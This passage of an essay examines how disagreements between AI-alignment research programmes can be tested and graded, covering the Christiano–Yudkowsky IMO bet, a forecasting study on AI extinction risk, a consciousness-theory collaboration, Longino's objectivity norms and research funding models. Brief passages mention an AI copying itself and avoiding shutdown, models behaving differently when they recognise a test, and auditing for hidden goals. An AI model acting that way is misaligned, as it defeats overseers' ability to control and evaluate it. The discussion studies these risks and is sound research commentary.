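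Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find an event in the next few years on which their forecasts conflicted, although forecasts so different ought to conflict on something. Yudkowsky named events that he thought were more likely if Christiano was right, including programmers of a certain calibre earning $10 million a year, someone spending $10 trillion to train one AI model, and the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano did not expect many programmers to earn that much. He also thought nobody would spend $10 trillion on one model until people had already faced the risk of misaligned AI.

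Christiano was willing to bet on economic growth, but Yudkowsky could have won that bet only if AI took over too quickly for the economy to double first. Christiano suggested paying Yudkowsky if, for example, the economy grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before, but admitted that a bet that paid out just before the end of the world was unsatisfying. They also looked for events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he could make bold predictions too, but found no clear disagreement there either.

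So each man had misjudged what the other's view implied about ordinary events, and their real disagreement was mostly about a short period that nobody had reached. A possibility that Rob Bensinger raised in a later discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky helps to explain why. There may be an algorithm, quite unlike current ones, that could do science as well as a person without vast computing power. Whether it exists is a fact about the world, and Bensinger did not see why the small effect of most past inventions should count against it. If it exists, the years before someone finds it might look exactly as Christiano expects.

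### Eight per cent against sixteen

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students. Contestants try to solve three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day. Christiano set out the terms of a bet in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The bet was on whether an AI built before the contest could win gold under contest conditions in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano also put the probability of an AI solving the hardest problem below 4%.

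Consider an observer who starts out equally confident in the two men and takes the odds as exactly 8% and 16%. If an AI wins gold, the observer's confidence in Yudkowsky should rise to 67%:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.16}{0.5 \times 0.16 + 0.5 \times 0.08} \approx 0.67$$

If no AI wins gold, it should fall only to 48%, because both men thought that outcome likely:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.84}{0.5 \times 0.84 + 0.5 \times 0.92} \approx 0.48$$

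Christiano measured "epistemic credit" in bits, where one bit doubles the odds. A gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one bit, and no gold medal would earn Christiano about an eighth of a bit.

One commenter thought doubling the odds was far too much, since neither man had put much work into the question, and suggested multiplying them by about 1.05. That would move the observer only from 50% to 51%. Christiano largely agreed. He wrote that the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, whereas people wanted to know whose model of AI was right.

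Even at full value, bets like this one accumulate slowly. To become 95% confident in Yudkowsky, the observer needs about 4.25 bits. If these unlikely events really happen 16% of the time, most bets will end with nothing happening and a small loss for him. His average gain per bet is only

$$0.16 \times 1 - 0.84 \times 0.13 \approx 0.05 \text{ bits,}$$

so the observer would need about 85 independent bets. If one man had said 90% and the other 10%, two results in the same direction would have taken the observer to nearly 99%. This is why it mattered so much that they could not find a sharper disagreement.

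### The gold medals of July 2025

Before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained how he would interpret the outcome in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary or formal language, but only complete solutions would count. A company could not make a hundred attempts and report the best one. He also addressed an ambiguity about the deadline in the original exchange, where Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing "by end of 2025" but Christiano's written terms required an AI built before the contest. Christiano said he would have given 10% instead of 8% if companies could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year.

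In July, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a score of 35 out of 42, the minimum for gold. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* reports that both systems solved the first five problems but not the sixth. The president of the IMO confirmed Google's score. OpenAI, which had not worked with the organisers, asked three former medallists to grade its proofs. The mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing such results when companies choose their own test conditions, because a team can greatly improve its score by, for instance, submitting only the best of many attempts. But Christiano had already said that he would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. According to a commenter on his original post, the market resolved to "yes" with his confirmation.

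That settled the question they had bet on, but it is much less clear what the medals showed about takeoff. Christiano had said in 2022 that a gold medal might raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. He had also said that a medal would reveal little about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem-proving, or about how well extrapolating trends works, because there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. Yudkowsky described the failed offers in a comment on the post, but did not say what he would conclude from either result. The discussion there records Christiano's concession, but neither man said what it meant. One reader wrote afterwards, "I've lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were."

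Either side can read the medals as support for its view. Google's previous system scored 28 in 2024, though with more time, so a rise to 35 looks like steady progress. But Noam Brown of OpenAI said that his company's result came from a small team pursuing an idea few had believed in, which sounds more like a sudden advance. Nobody had agreed in advance to treat either fact as evidence, so neither should count for much.

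The bet also did not measure how an AI would win gold, and the method was a surprise. Christiano had mainly worried that a more traditional theorem-prover would win in a year with a low threshold. Instead, Google and OpenAI both used language models with methods they described as general. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* considers this more important than the medals. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* was less impressed, because all five solved problems were significantly easier than the hardest one Google's specialised system had solved a year earlier.

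Others besides Yudkowsky beat Christiano's forecast. A commenter in 2022 thought most deep learning researchers would give odds higher than 16%, and another reader gave 30%. The medals support those people at least as well as they support Yudkowsky, and someone could have given high odds simply by expecting existing methods to keep improving. Christiano had been uneasy about this from the start and would have preferred a bet in which Yudkowsky held the more unusual opinion.

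### Eight weeks of structured argument

Christiano and Yudkowsky came across their question in conversation, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) searched for one systematically. In 2022 it had held a tournament that included AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with exceptionally good records at predicting events. The AI experts thought AI much more likely to cause human extinction this century than the superforecasters did. The two groups often agreed about short-term developments in AI, but neither persuaded the other about extinction.

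The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a follow-up in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 people who were sceptical of the danger, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about it. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, had suggested some of the worried experts. For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median worried participant.

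The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Median forecast | Sceptical group | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at most economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
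| Extinction or another severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force in the world | 2450 | 2045 |

The groups barely converged on the main question, and not all of the change came from argument. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues note in the full report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, that six worried participants lowered their estimates. Three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the obstacle.

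The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100. For each candidate, they estimated how likely the event was and what they would believe if it did or did not happen. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average narrow their disagreement by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48.

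For most participants, another question would have been somewhat more informative, but even that would not have changed their estimates much. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a fairly informative question, in which a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% thinks some event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the sceptic's estimate rises to 3.4%, and if it doesn't, it falls to 0.4%. Either way, the sceptic remains far from the worried group.

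A single question can settle even a strong disagreement. Suppose two people agree that the chance of catastrophe is 30% if some event happens by 2030 and zero if it doesn't. One thinks the event 80% likely and the other 1%, so their overall estimates are 24% and 0.3%. Once they know in 2030 whether the event happened, their estimates will be the same. The study found no such question, because the groups differed less about what would happen by 2030 than about what to conclude from it. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests instead that strong disagreement makes this result likely, since people whose dispute could be settled by one question would already disagree less, but the example shows that they need not.

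The groups also wanted different evidence. The worried participants' best cruxes were mostly about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies or of an AI actually seeking power. A successful alignment experiment might therefore reassure the worried group without changing the sceptics' minds. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. That may be sensible, because a trusted colleague may know something new, but if everyone in a group waits for everyone else, the group will respond slowly to any result.

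Even after so much work, the wording of the questions was not always clear. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement could not tell whether an AI could satisfy the METR question just by restarting copies of itself after a shutdown, or would have to break into secure computing clusters, which the reader thought much harder.

The institute traced some of the remaining disagreement to general outlook. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group noted that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. The worried group also trusted theoretical arguments with many steps more than the sceptics did. One commenter defended such arguments by pointing out that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whoever has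 to make them, and that it is a very bad sign when they fail to persuade people with good forecasting records. The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that skill at predicting ordinary events carries over to an unprecedented one.

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is the journal version of the study. Most of the study's questions will not have answers until 2030, and the institute has not said in advance how much those answers should count. It asks whether we should trust a side about 2100 if that side turns out to be right about the AI of 2030. The participants are better placed than anyone to answer, and they could still do so before the results come in.

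### Two theories of consciousness

Neuroscientists have tried a more demanding version of the method on two theories of how the brain produces consciousness. According to *global neuronal workspace theory*, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it across a wide network, especially through the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain. *Integrated information theory* identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, and its supporters expect to find this network mainly at the back of the brain.

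Leading supporters of global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory joined a group of neutral researchers, the Cogitate consortium, to design a test of both theories. Their plan, *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023), stated in advance what each theory predicted, and the collaborators also registered what would count as a pass or a failure. Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data, so that no theorist could adjust the analysis to suit a theory. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

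The teams showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols, each for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They recorded brain activity with scanners and magnetic sensors, and with electrodes that some epilepsy patients already had in their brains.

| Question | Integrated information prediction | Workspace prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what the person sees? | Best at the back, and the front adds nothing | At the front too | The type of picture showed up in both places, but the direction a face was turned showed up clearly only at the back |
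| What happens while the picture is visible? | Activity at the back continues throughout | The front responds briefly when the picture appears and again when it disappears | Some activity at the back continued, though not for direction, and the front responded only when the picture appeared |
| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts | The front with areas further back, briefly | Neither pattern appeared on the measure chosen in advance |

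The worst result for workspace theory was the missing response at the front of the brain when a picture vanished. The person's experience plainly changes at that moment, so the workspace should have registered it, but none of the 655 electrodes at the front showed the predicted pattern. Weak equipment is a poor explanation, because the same electrodes detected the picture's appearance and electrodes elsewhere in the brain detected its disappearance. The worst result for integrated information theory was the lack of lasting synchronisation at the back of the brain. Its supporters have a better excuse, because in one analysis only 12 electrodes covered the early visual areas that mattered, compared with 472 at the front.

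Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. They said they were following Lakatos and had learned more from failed predictions than from successful ones. That is an odd use of Lakatos, who gave credit mainly for surprising predictions that came true. By his standard, the lasting activity at the back of the brain was a success for integrated information theory, although other theories that locate consciousness there may predict it too.

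The consortium had expected the two sides to interpret the results differently, so it published a response from each alongside its own. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) reports that supporters of workspace theory also published their reading of the data. Both camps were willing to be tested again. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes further experiments planned on monkeys and mice. Its co-authors include Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi from the integrated information camp and Lionel Naccache from the workspace camp.

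The test could not have forced either side to give up its theory. Each theory has a mathematical or computational core, which is hard to test directly, and a claim about how the brain implements it. The consortium tested the claims about the brain and acknowledged that supporters could revise them and keep the core. In Lakatos's terms, both sides had agreed to risk only the protective belt. Although they had agreed on every prediction in advance, the consortium had no formal method for weighting the predictions and combining successes and failures across them and across recording techniques, and it called for one.

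### Connecting a result to the hard core

A bet or joint experiment can settle the claim that the two sides wrote down. The result is evidence about a programme's hard core only if both sides also said beforehand how much it would change their confidence in that core.

Christiano did this when he said that a gold medal might raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. Since he gave the medal an 8% chance, consistency required him to lower that 30% slightly if no AI won:

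$$\frac{0.30 - 0.08 \times 0.50}{0.92} \approx 0.28$$

Yudkowsky made no matching commitment. If every AI had failed, he could have accepted the loss of an eighth of a bit and kept his view of takeoff. Nothing forces people to honour such commitments, and Christiano qualified his with a "maybe", but a public number at least lets others ask whether he has changed his view.

The Forecasting Research Institute's participants on both sides went further and gave such numbers for many questions. Most of the numbers showed weak connections between events before 2030 and catastrophe by 2100. This disappointed anyone who hoped to end the dispute, but it was useful to learn without waiting until 2030.

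Alignment schools could use the same procedure before they fund an experiment. Before an auditing game in which agent foundations researchers choose the hidden goals, for example, researchers from both schools could state their probability that training and testing will keep much more capable AI safe, and what it would become after each result. Suppose a prosaic researcher's probability would drop from 70% to 50% if the auditors missed the goals, while an agent foundations researcher's would rise only from 10% to 11% if the auditors found them. The game could then change the prosaic researcher's mind somewhat, but it could barely change the other's. Knowing this, the two could look for a better experiment before anyone trained a model.

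## Does criticism from many viewpoints make evaluation objective?

A bet or a joint experiment tests only the claims that the two sides thought to write down, so it can't test an assumption they both take for granted. The philosopher Helen Longino built an account of scientific objectivity around this problem in two books, *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002). Scientists rarely notice their own assumptions, so on her view a scientific community is objective to the degree that criticism can expose and change them. Her account describes a fair procedure for criticising theories, not a way to rank them, and people could use the same procedure on alignment programmes.

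### Background assumptions

Longino's *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996) summarises the view she calls contextual empiricism. It holds that observations and experiments are the firmest grounds for judging a theory, but that a theory always goes beyond them. Physicists, for example, draw conclusions about particles from a detector's signals, and other scientists propose a cause for a correlation. The data contain only signals or correlations, so logic alone cannot lead from them to particles or causes. Scientists also need background assumptions, such as a theory of how the detector works. Two scientists with different assumptions can therefore use the same data as evidence for different hypotheses.

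Some of these assumptions come from outside science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) lists feminist and environmentalist criticism of mainstream science among the reasons philosophers took up the subject. Many of Longino's examples are feminist ones. For example, biology textbooks described fertilisation as energetic sperm acting on a passive egg. Longino argues that ideas about men and women made this picture seem plausible, and that the picture then made those ideas seem natural. Models in which egg and sperm act on each other showed that the egg contributes a good deal, which a biologist who found the old picture obvious had little reason to look for.

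Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 also relied on a background assumption. The model's good behaviour was reassuring only if it would behave the same way when it did not recognise a test. Researchers tested this assumption by suppressing the model's awareness of being tested. Longino hopes criticism will open background assumptions to this kind of testing.

### Four norms

Critics can do this only if they do not share the assumption and the community has to listen to them. Longino sets four conditions.

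| Norm | What Longino requires | What it would mean for alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Venues | Public forums for criticising evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning | A critic of a programme can publish where its researchers will read the criticism |
| Uptake | The community's beliefs change over time in response to criticism | Researchers answer objections, and revise their claims when they have no answer |
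| Public standards | Recognised criteria that critics can appeal to | Each school says what would count as success and as failure |
| Tempered equality of intellectual authority | Consensus comes from discussion among all relevant perspectives, not from political or economic power | An argument's weight does not depend on who employs the person making it |

If a journal printed every objection but its readers ignored them, it would satisfy the first norm but not the second, uptake. Uptake does not require a community to accept every criticism, however. Lari (2024), in *What counts as relevant criticism?*, takes Longino to require a response, which can be a defence of what the community already does.

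Public standards require researchers to answer criticism that bears on their aims, but not other criticism. The equality is "tempered" because Longino thinks people's authority on a question can depend on their training or past record.

### Can schools with different standards criticise each other?

The third norm looks hard for alignment research to meet. If an agent foundations researcher wants a theorem and a prosaic researcher wants a tested model, it is unclear which public standards a critic could appeal to.

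Longino starts from the fact that standards can overlap without matching. She compares Kuhn's five values with six she finds in feminist writing about science. The feminist list includes new frameworks rather than consistency with accepted ones, and many kinds of entity rather than simplicity. It also includes explanations in which causes act on each other, research that meets human needs, and research that people can take part in without rare expertise or costly equipment. Only agreement with the data is on both lists. Feminist scientists such as Ruth Bleier and Anne Fausto-Sterling used this shared value to attack research that claimed biological causes for differences between the sexes. They pointed to faulty designs and bad statistics, which the researchers they criticised were also committed to avoiding.

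Critics can also question standards, one at a time, while holding others constant. Conventional economic models treat a household as a single actor whose head decides for everyone. An economist might defend this as simpler than a model in which family members have conflicting interests. Suppose both models fit the data equally well. Longino says that simplicity could then rule out the second model only if someone showed that simpler theories are more likely to be true. Without such a reason, the preference for simplicity just protects the assumption that a household acts as one.

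An alignment reviewer might likewise mark down an agent foundations paper because it has no connection with current machine learning. This requirement resembles Kuhn's criterion of consistency with accepted theories, and favours whichever programme developed alongside the accepted methods. The paper's author can challenge the requirement while still accepting the aim both schools share, making far more capable systems safe. The reviewer then has to argue that a connection with current methods is a good guide to achieving that aim, and the author has to argue the same for a theorem.

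The account gives the two sides a fair way to argue and exposes both sides' assumptions to more criticism, but it doesn't guarantee that either side will win or that they will agree. They may eventually disagree about which standard to hold constant, and the four norms include no rule for what to do then.

Philip Kitcher objected to Longino's view of such lasting disagreement. In *The Third Way*, a review of her second book, Kitcher (2002) called her account of the social side of knowledge fruitful but found her favoured version of pluralism "unclear and unmotivated". For alignment, pluralism is easier to defend as a temporary policy than as a permanent one. If one school believes that training and testing will keep a certain very capable system safe, and another believes they will not, one of them is wrong about that system, and it makes sense to keep both schools going while nobody knows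 which.

### Criticism of a community's goals

Lari found a conflict in Longino's account. Longino says that a community has to answer only criticism that bears on its goals, but also that those goals should be open to criticism. Someone who wants the community to pursue different goals is not helping it reach its current ones, so by the first principle the community may ignore the critic.

Lari's example comes from economics. Some feminist economists want the discipline to study everything people need to live, including unpaid care, and to use interviews and fieldwork as well as statistics. Most mainstream economists define their subject by its methods, such as models of rational choice and equilibrium, so they see this as a request to do something other than economics. They have mostly not replied. Lari found hardly any references in mainstream economics journals to a 1995 article by Julie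 Nelson that challenged the usual definition, even though a leading journal had published it.

Lari's solution is to separate arguments about how to reach an agreed goal from arguments about the goal itself. In the first kind, only criticism that bears on the goal needs an answer. In the second, critics can appeal to the general aims of science, such as useful knowledge or human welfare, and they then deserve a reply, though not necessarily agreement. Economists could reply, for instance, that sociologists are better placed to do the fieldwork.

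On this distinction, the three alignment programmes are better placed than the economists. An agent foundations researcher who says that tests on weak models reveal little about strong ones is criticising how prosaic researchers pursue a goal that the two groups share. Prosaic researchers therefore can't dismiss the point as irrelevant to their goals.

Critics from AI ethics, the field that studies fairness, accountability and the harm that AI systems already do, often question the priorities of alignment research. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* describes a "distraction argument" that concern about unlikely catastrophes takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. An alignment researcher cannot rebut this argument by saying that it won't help anyone align a superintelligence, because the critic is asking whether that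 should be the priority. The researcher would have to defend the priority, for example by arguing that catastrophe is more likely than the critic thinks.

Safety researchers object in return that calls for justice or inclusivity are too vague for engineers to build into a model. This "scoping argument" is about means, and ethics researchers want deployed systems to change, so by their own standards they should answer it.

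### Who counts as a qualified critic?

Tempered equality lets a community give less authority to people without the right training. But someone has to decide what the right training is, and a school under criticism has an interest in setting the requirement high. MIRI may have been right that Open Philanthropy's reviewers needed much more discussion, but a school that said this of every critic could dismiss any criticism.

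Strict credentials would also have excluded some good criticism. The anonymous reader who answered Altair said they had not worked in AI safety, yet made the strong point that a theory of agency should already help to explain humans and present models. Longino's duty of inclusion covers this case, because she says that criticism may come from any number of viewpoints and that a community may not exclude one arbitrarily. Her norm is easiest to apply if credentials affect only how far people take a critic's word. For example, a reviewer's credentials matter if they say that a proof would take a graduate student two days, but if they point to a gap in the proof, anyone with enough mathematics can check it.

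Critics may need resources and permission as well as training. Longino reports that feminists in engineering and economics have objected to mathematical requirements far beyond what the work needs. In alignment, the barriers differ between programmes. Agent foundations is hard to criticise without considerable mathematics, while checking experiments on the most capable models requires computing power and often a company's permission. Each programme therefore loses a different group of potential critics, and some of the people best able to find fault with a programme may be unable to examine it.

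A different objection is that fair discussion is not enough. Lari mentions philosophers, including Janet Kourany, who think that scientists should commit to specific and correct values, such as equality. Longino's norms would admit researchers with bad values as long as they answered their critics. That is a serious worry about science in general, but writing such values into the procedure would defeat its purpose here. Rules that put preventing extinction first or fairness first would each favour a different set of researchers before any discussion.

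### Dissent in bad faith

If researchers must answer criticism, an opponent can use it to waste their time. A company that wants to delay a regulation, for example, could keep funding objections to the science behind it.

Lari lists two limits on criticism that other philosophers have drawn from Longino's account or added to it. Critics should not keep repeating an objection after receiving an adequate answer. And when many critics challenge a whole research programme, the work of replying should not fall unfairly on a few people. Both limits concern what critics do rather than their motives, which is sensible because motives are hard to establish and a dishonest critic may still have found a real mistake.

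It is hard to say when an answer to a criticism is adequate. After every success with a new model, Soares's side can object that the model is still not powerful enough for a real test. A prosaic researcher might call this repetition, while Soares could say that nobody has answered him yet. Critics could reduce the problem by saying what answer would satisfy them. If they then received it and raised the same objection again, everyone could see they were repeating themselves.

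The burden of replying to critics matters most for small programmes. Dewey spent a hundred hours on MIRI's agenda. If every sceptical machine-learning researcher had wanted to do the same, and MIRI had been obliged to answer each of them, its staff would have had little time for other work.

*Diversity and Dissent in the Social Sciences* (2011) examines the fear among organisation scholars that too much dissent was fragmenting their field. It traces this fear to two false assumptions: that a variety of approaches leads to fragmentation, and that a field needs an imposed consensus to prevent it. It adds that social scientists are unlikely to welcome diversity unless it comes with a norm of epistemic responsibility, roughly a duty to defend or revise one's claims when someone challenges them with reasons. In alignment, this duty should apply to critics as well as to the researchers they criticise.

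### Grading alignment research

Macroeconomics has already been judged by Longino's conditions. After the 2008 financial crisis, many economists blamed their models. Lari argued in *The problems of macroeconomics as institutional problems* that a deeper problem lay in the institutions that are supposed to make criticism effective.

Alignment research has good venues for criticism. Researchers publish much of their work on open forums, where a stranger can question it in the comments and often gets a reply. Altair answered the anonymous reader there, and Shai challenged Sharkey's claims about parameter decomposition under the post. Open Philanthropy published most of the reviews of three MIRI papers, and Soares published a response. However, a newcomer may have to search long comment threads for the best objection to a programme.

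AI companies have a less consistent record. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published results that counted against its own favourite method. But Amodei's case for scaling up neural networks was unreleased while its assumptions were shaping the field, so outsiders could not examine them. Anthropic does not release Claude's parameters either, so outsiders need the company's help to repeat the experiment on Claude's awareness of tests.

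Researchers often accept technical criticism, but their core assumptions have changed much less. Jessica Taylor published clarifications after a reviewer found gaps in a MIRI proof, and the DeepMind team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after other methods outperformed them. Ideas have also crossed between schools, as when machine-learning researchers took up MIRI's question of how to build an AI that accepts correction. But Soares and researchers in the prosaic programme disagreed as much in 2023 as in 2016 about whether developers need a principled understanding of how AI systems reason. Either the schools are ignoring each other's criticism or each has answers that it finds adequate, and counting changed minds cannot show which.

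The field does better on public standards within schools than between them. Mathematicians agree on how to check a proof, and some interpretability researchers have started to replace reconstruction scores with tasks that have known answers. The schools share a final aim but agree little on how to measure progress towards it. Most researchers have not said publicly what result would show that their own programme was failing, so critics cannot hold them to such a statement.

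Alignment research does worst on Longino's norm of equality of authority, which says that consensus should not come from economic power. Companies that sell AI employ many prosaic researchers and decide who may study their best models, while agent foundations has depended on a small number of willing funders. This affects what anyone can conclude from a programme's popularity. Dewey counted it against agent foundations that few AI researchers strongly supported the programme. By Longino's norm, this is good evidence only if those researchers made up their minds by weighing the arguments, and jobs and access to models probably influenced some of them too.

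### How separate are AI safety and AI ethics?

The only large measurement relevant to this norm concerns a wider division, between AI ethics and AI safety, which includes alignment. For *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard irrelevant papers. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They called a paper "pure safety" if it matched only safety keywords, "pure ethics" if it matched only ethics keywords, and "mixed" if it matched both. Only 9.5% of the papers were mixed. Roytburg and Miller classified authors in the same way, by the keywords in all their papers. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking those who had written a paper together.

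| Measure | Result | With labels shuffled at random |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers' collaborations that are with other safety researchers | 73.5% | Significantly lower |
| Ethics researchers' collaborations that are with other ethics researchers | 68.2% | Significantly lower |
| Safety–ethics pairs connected through at most five co-author links | 16.9% | 21.5% |
| Shortest safety–ethics paths that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |

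For the last column, Roytburg and Miller kept the network unchanged but assigned the safety and ethics labels at random. The comparison shows how much of each result comes from the division between the fields and how much from the general shape of the network.

People in each field mostly write papers with others in that field, and the figure for five links suggests that the two groups are somewhat harder to connect than they would be by chance. The claim that a few people hold the fields together has weaker support. In any network with some very prolific authors, many paths will run through them, and the real figure of 58.0% is not far above the random one. Roytburg and Miller also call the connection fragile because the top 1% carry no paths once the 100 best-connected authors are removed, but the same thing happens when the labels are shuffled.

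Roytburg and Miller's headline figure is that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field. This is hard to reconcile with their classification of 51% of the people in the network as mixed. They may have left out some of the mixed authors' collaborations, or counted two mixed authors as belonging to the same field. The size of the mixed group also makes "schism", their word for the division, seem too strong. A single paper using both vocabularies was enough to put a researcher in that group, but half the regular authors had written at least one.

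Co-authorship is also an imperfect measure of the uptake of criticism that Longino cares about, since opponents can read and answer each other for years without writing a paper together. Citations would have measured uptake more closely, but Roytburg and Miller had reasons to distrust them and did not study them. They also used only conference papers, so they missed the forum posts and company reports in which much of the alignment debate takes place. Their results don't show how far agent foundations researchers are from prosaic ones.

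Their proposals nevertheless fit Longino's norms well. They want joint conference tracks with review panels from both fields, which would give ethics researchers a venue and some authority in judging safety work. They also suggest shared benchmarks, which might test a model both on resisting jailbreaks and on treating social groups fairly, so that neither field could ignore a trade-off between the two. The association they wrote the paper for exists partly to unite safety and ethics, but its call for papers put them in separate tracks.

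### Critics with the same background

Even a large group of critics can miss an assumption that they all share. All four technical advisers who helped Open Philanthropy judge MIRI in 2016 also co-wrote, with two others, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out five problems for safety research that same year. They did not agree about everything, but people who have just written a research agenda together are likely to share some views about what useful research looks like, so a funder should not count their opinions as four independent ones.

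Suppose a programme depends on a false assumption, and each of four reviewers has a 30% chance of noticing it. If their chances are independent, at least one of them will probably notice:

$$1 - 0.7^4 \approx 0.76$$

If the four think so much alike that either all of them notice or none does, the chance is still only 30%, and a fifth reviewer like them adds nothing. An outsider who knows less, and has only a 20% chance of noticing, would raise it to 44% if that chance is independent of the others':

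$$1 - 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.44$$

Real reviewers fall between these extremes. The more alike they are, the more a funder gains by replacing one of them with a less expert outsider.

Alignment schools tend to share an assumption contained in the usual description of their goal, which is to make AI systems act as people intend. According to Roytburg and Miller, ethics researchers ask whose values and interests an AI system's objective represents. A prosaic researcher can train a model to satisfy its raters without asking who chose the raters. A theorist can prove a theorem about an agent that accepts correction without specifying who will correct it, and an interpretability researcher can find a model's goal without asking whether it was fair to give the model that goal. The three schools could criticise one another for years without raising the ethics researchers' question. If a review panel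 included one ethics researcher, a team that wanted to build a correctable AI would probably have to say who would be allowed to correct it, and a funder could use the answer whichever school it favoured.

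## How can funders and AI training grade research without a neutral standard?

A funder can't wait for the schools to agree, because a programme without money may not survive that long. AI companies face a similar choice, because they hope AI systems will do much of the future alignment research, and to train those systems someone has to decide which research deserves a high mark. A funder can at least support several programmes at once, and the case for doing so doesn't depend on knowing which is best.

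### Ten teams and two programmes

Philip Kitcher, who later criticised Longino's pluralism, argued in 1990 that a scientific community can do better if some of its members work on an approach that all of them consider inferior. If every scientist joins the approach that looks most promising, the last to join may add almost nothing, when they could have given a neglected approach a real chance.

Suppose a funder has ten teams to divide between programmes A and B, which succeed or fail independently. In this invented example, $n$ teams give A a success probability of $0.6(1-0.5^n)$ and B one of $0.3(1-0.5^n)$. A's first team raises its chance of success by 0.30, its second by 0.15, and each later team by half as much as the one before, so A's chance never reaches 0.6.

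Ten teams on A give a 0.60 chance of success. If three of them move to B, A's chance falls by less than half a percentage point, to 0.595, while B's rises from nothing to 0.263. The chance that at least one programme succeeds is then

$$1-(1-0.595)(1-0.263)\approx 0.70$$

Supporters of B would say the funder has the ceilings backwards, and that B's is 0.6 and A's is 0.3. The last two columns give the chance of at least one success under each view.

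| Teams on A | Teams on B | If A has the higher ceiling | If B has the higher ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Both schools should prefer the seven–three split to giving their own programme everything, so they can accept it without agreeing on which programme is better. An equal split is better still for B's supporters and only very slightly worse for A's. Even someone who thinks B is worthless would lose less than two percentage points from an equal split.

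The result depends on how quickly the benefit of adding teams shrinks. If 0.9 replaces 0.5 in both formulas, each team adds nearly as much as the one before. Ten teams on A then give 0.39, while the seven–three split gives 0.37, so A's supporters would want all ten. Splitting is also a bad idea if a programme needs a large group before it can achieve anything. Nobody has measured either effect for alignment.

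The calculation also assumes that the two results are independent. If B could work only if A also works, B's three teams would add nothing. If the core assumptions conflict so that at most one programme can succeed, the chance that one does is the sum of the two chances, which is 0.86 for the seven–three split. Disagreement between the schools is therefore a reason to fund both.

The model also treats the teams as interchangeable, although a specialist in training language models can't quickly switch to proving theorems about agents. And it assumes that a failed programme does no harm, which critics of RLHF would dispute because they think RLHF mainly made AI more capable.

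The most doubtful assumption is that people will recognise a success. Chemists who use two methods to look for a molecule's structure can usually tell which method has found it. If developers could not tell which alignment programme had succeeded, and had to pick one programme's methods at random, the seven–three split would give them a 0.43 chance of picking methods that work. That is lower than their chance if all ten teams worked on the better programme. The split is safer if developers can apply both programmes' methods to the same system, or if they hold back whenever researchers from either programme object.

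### A fund that listens to enthusiasts

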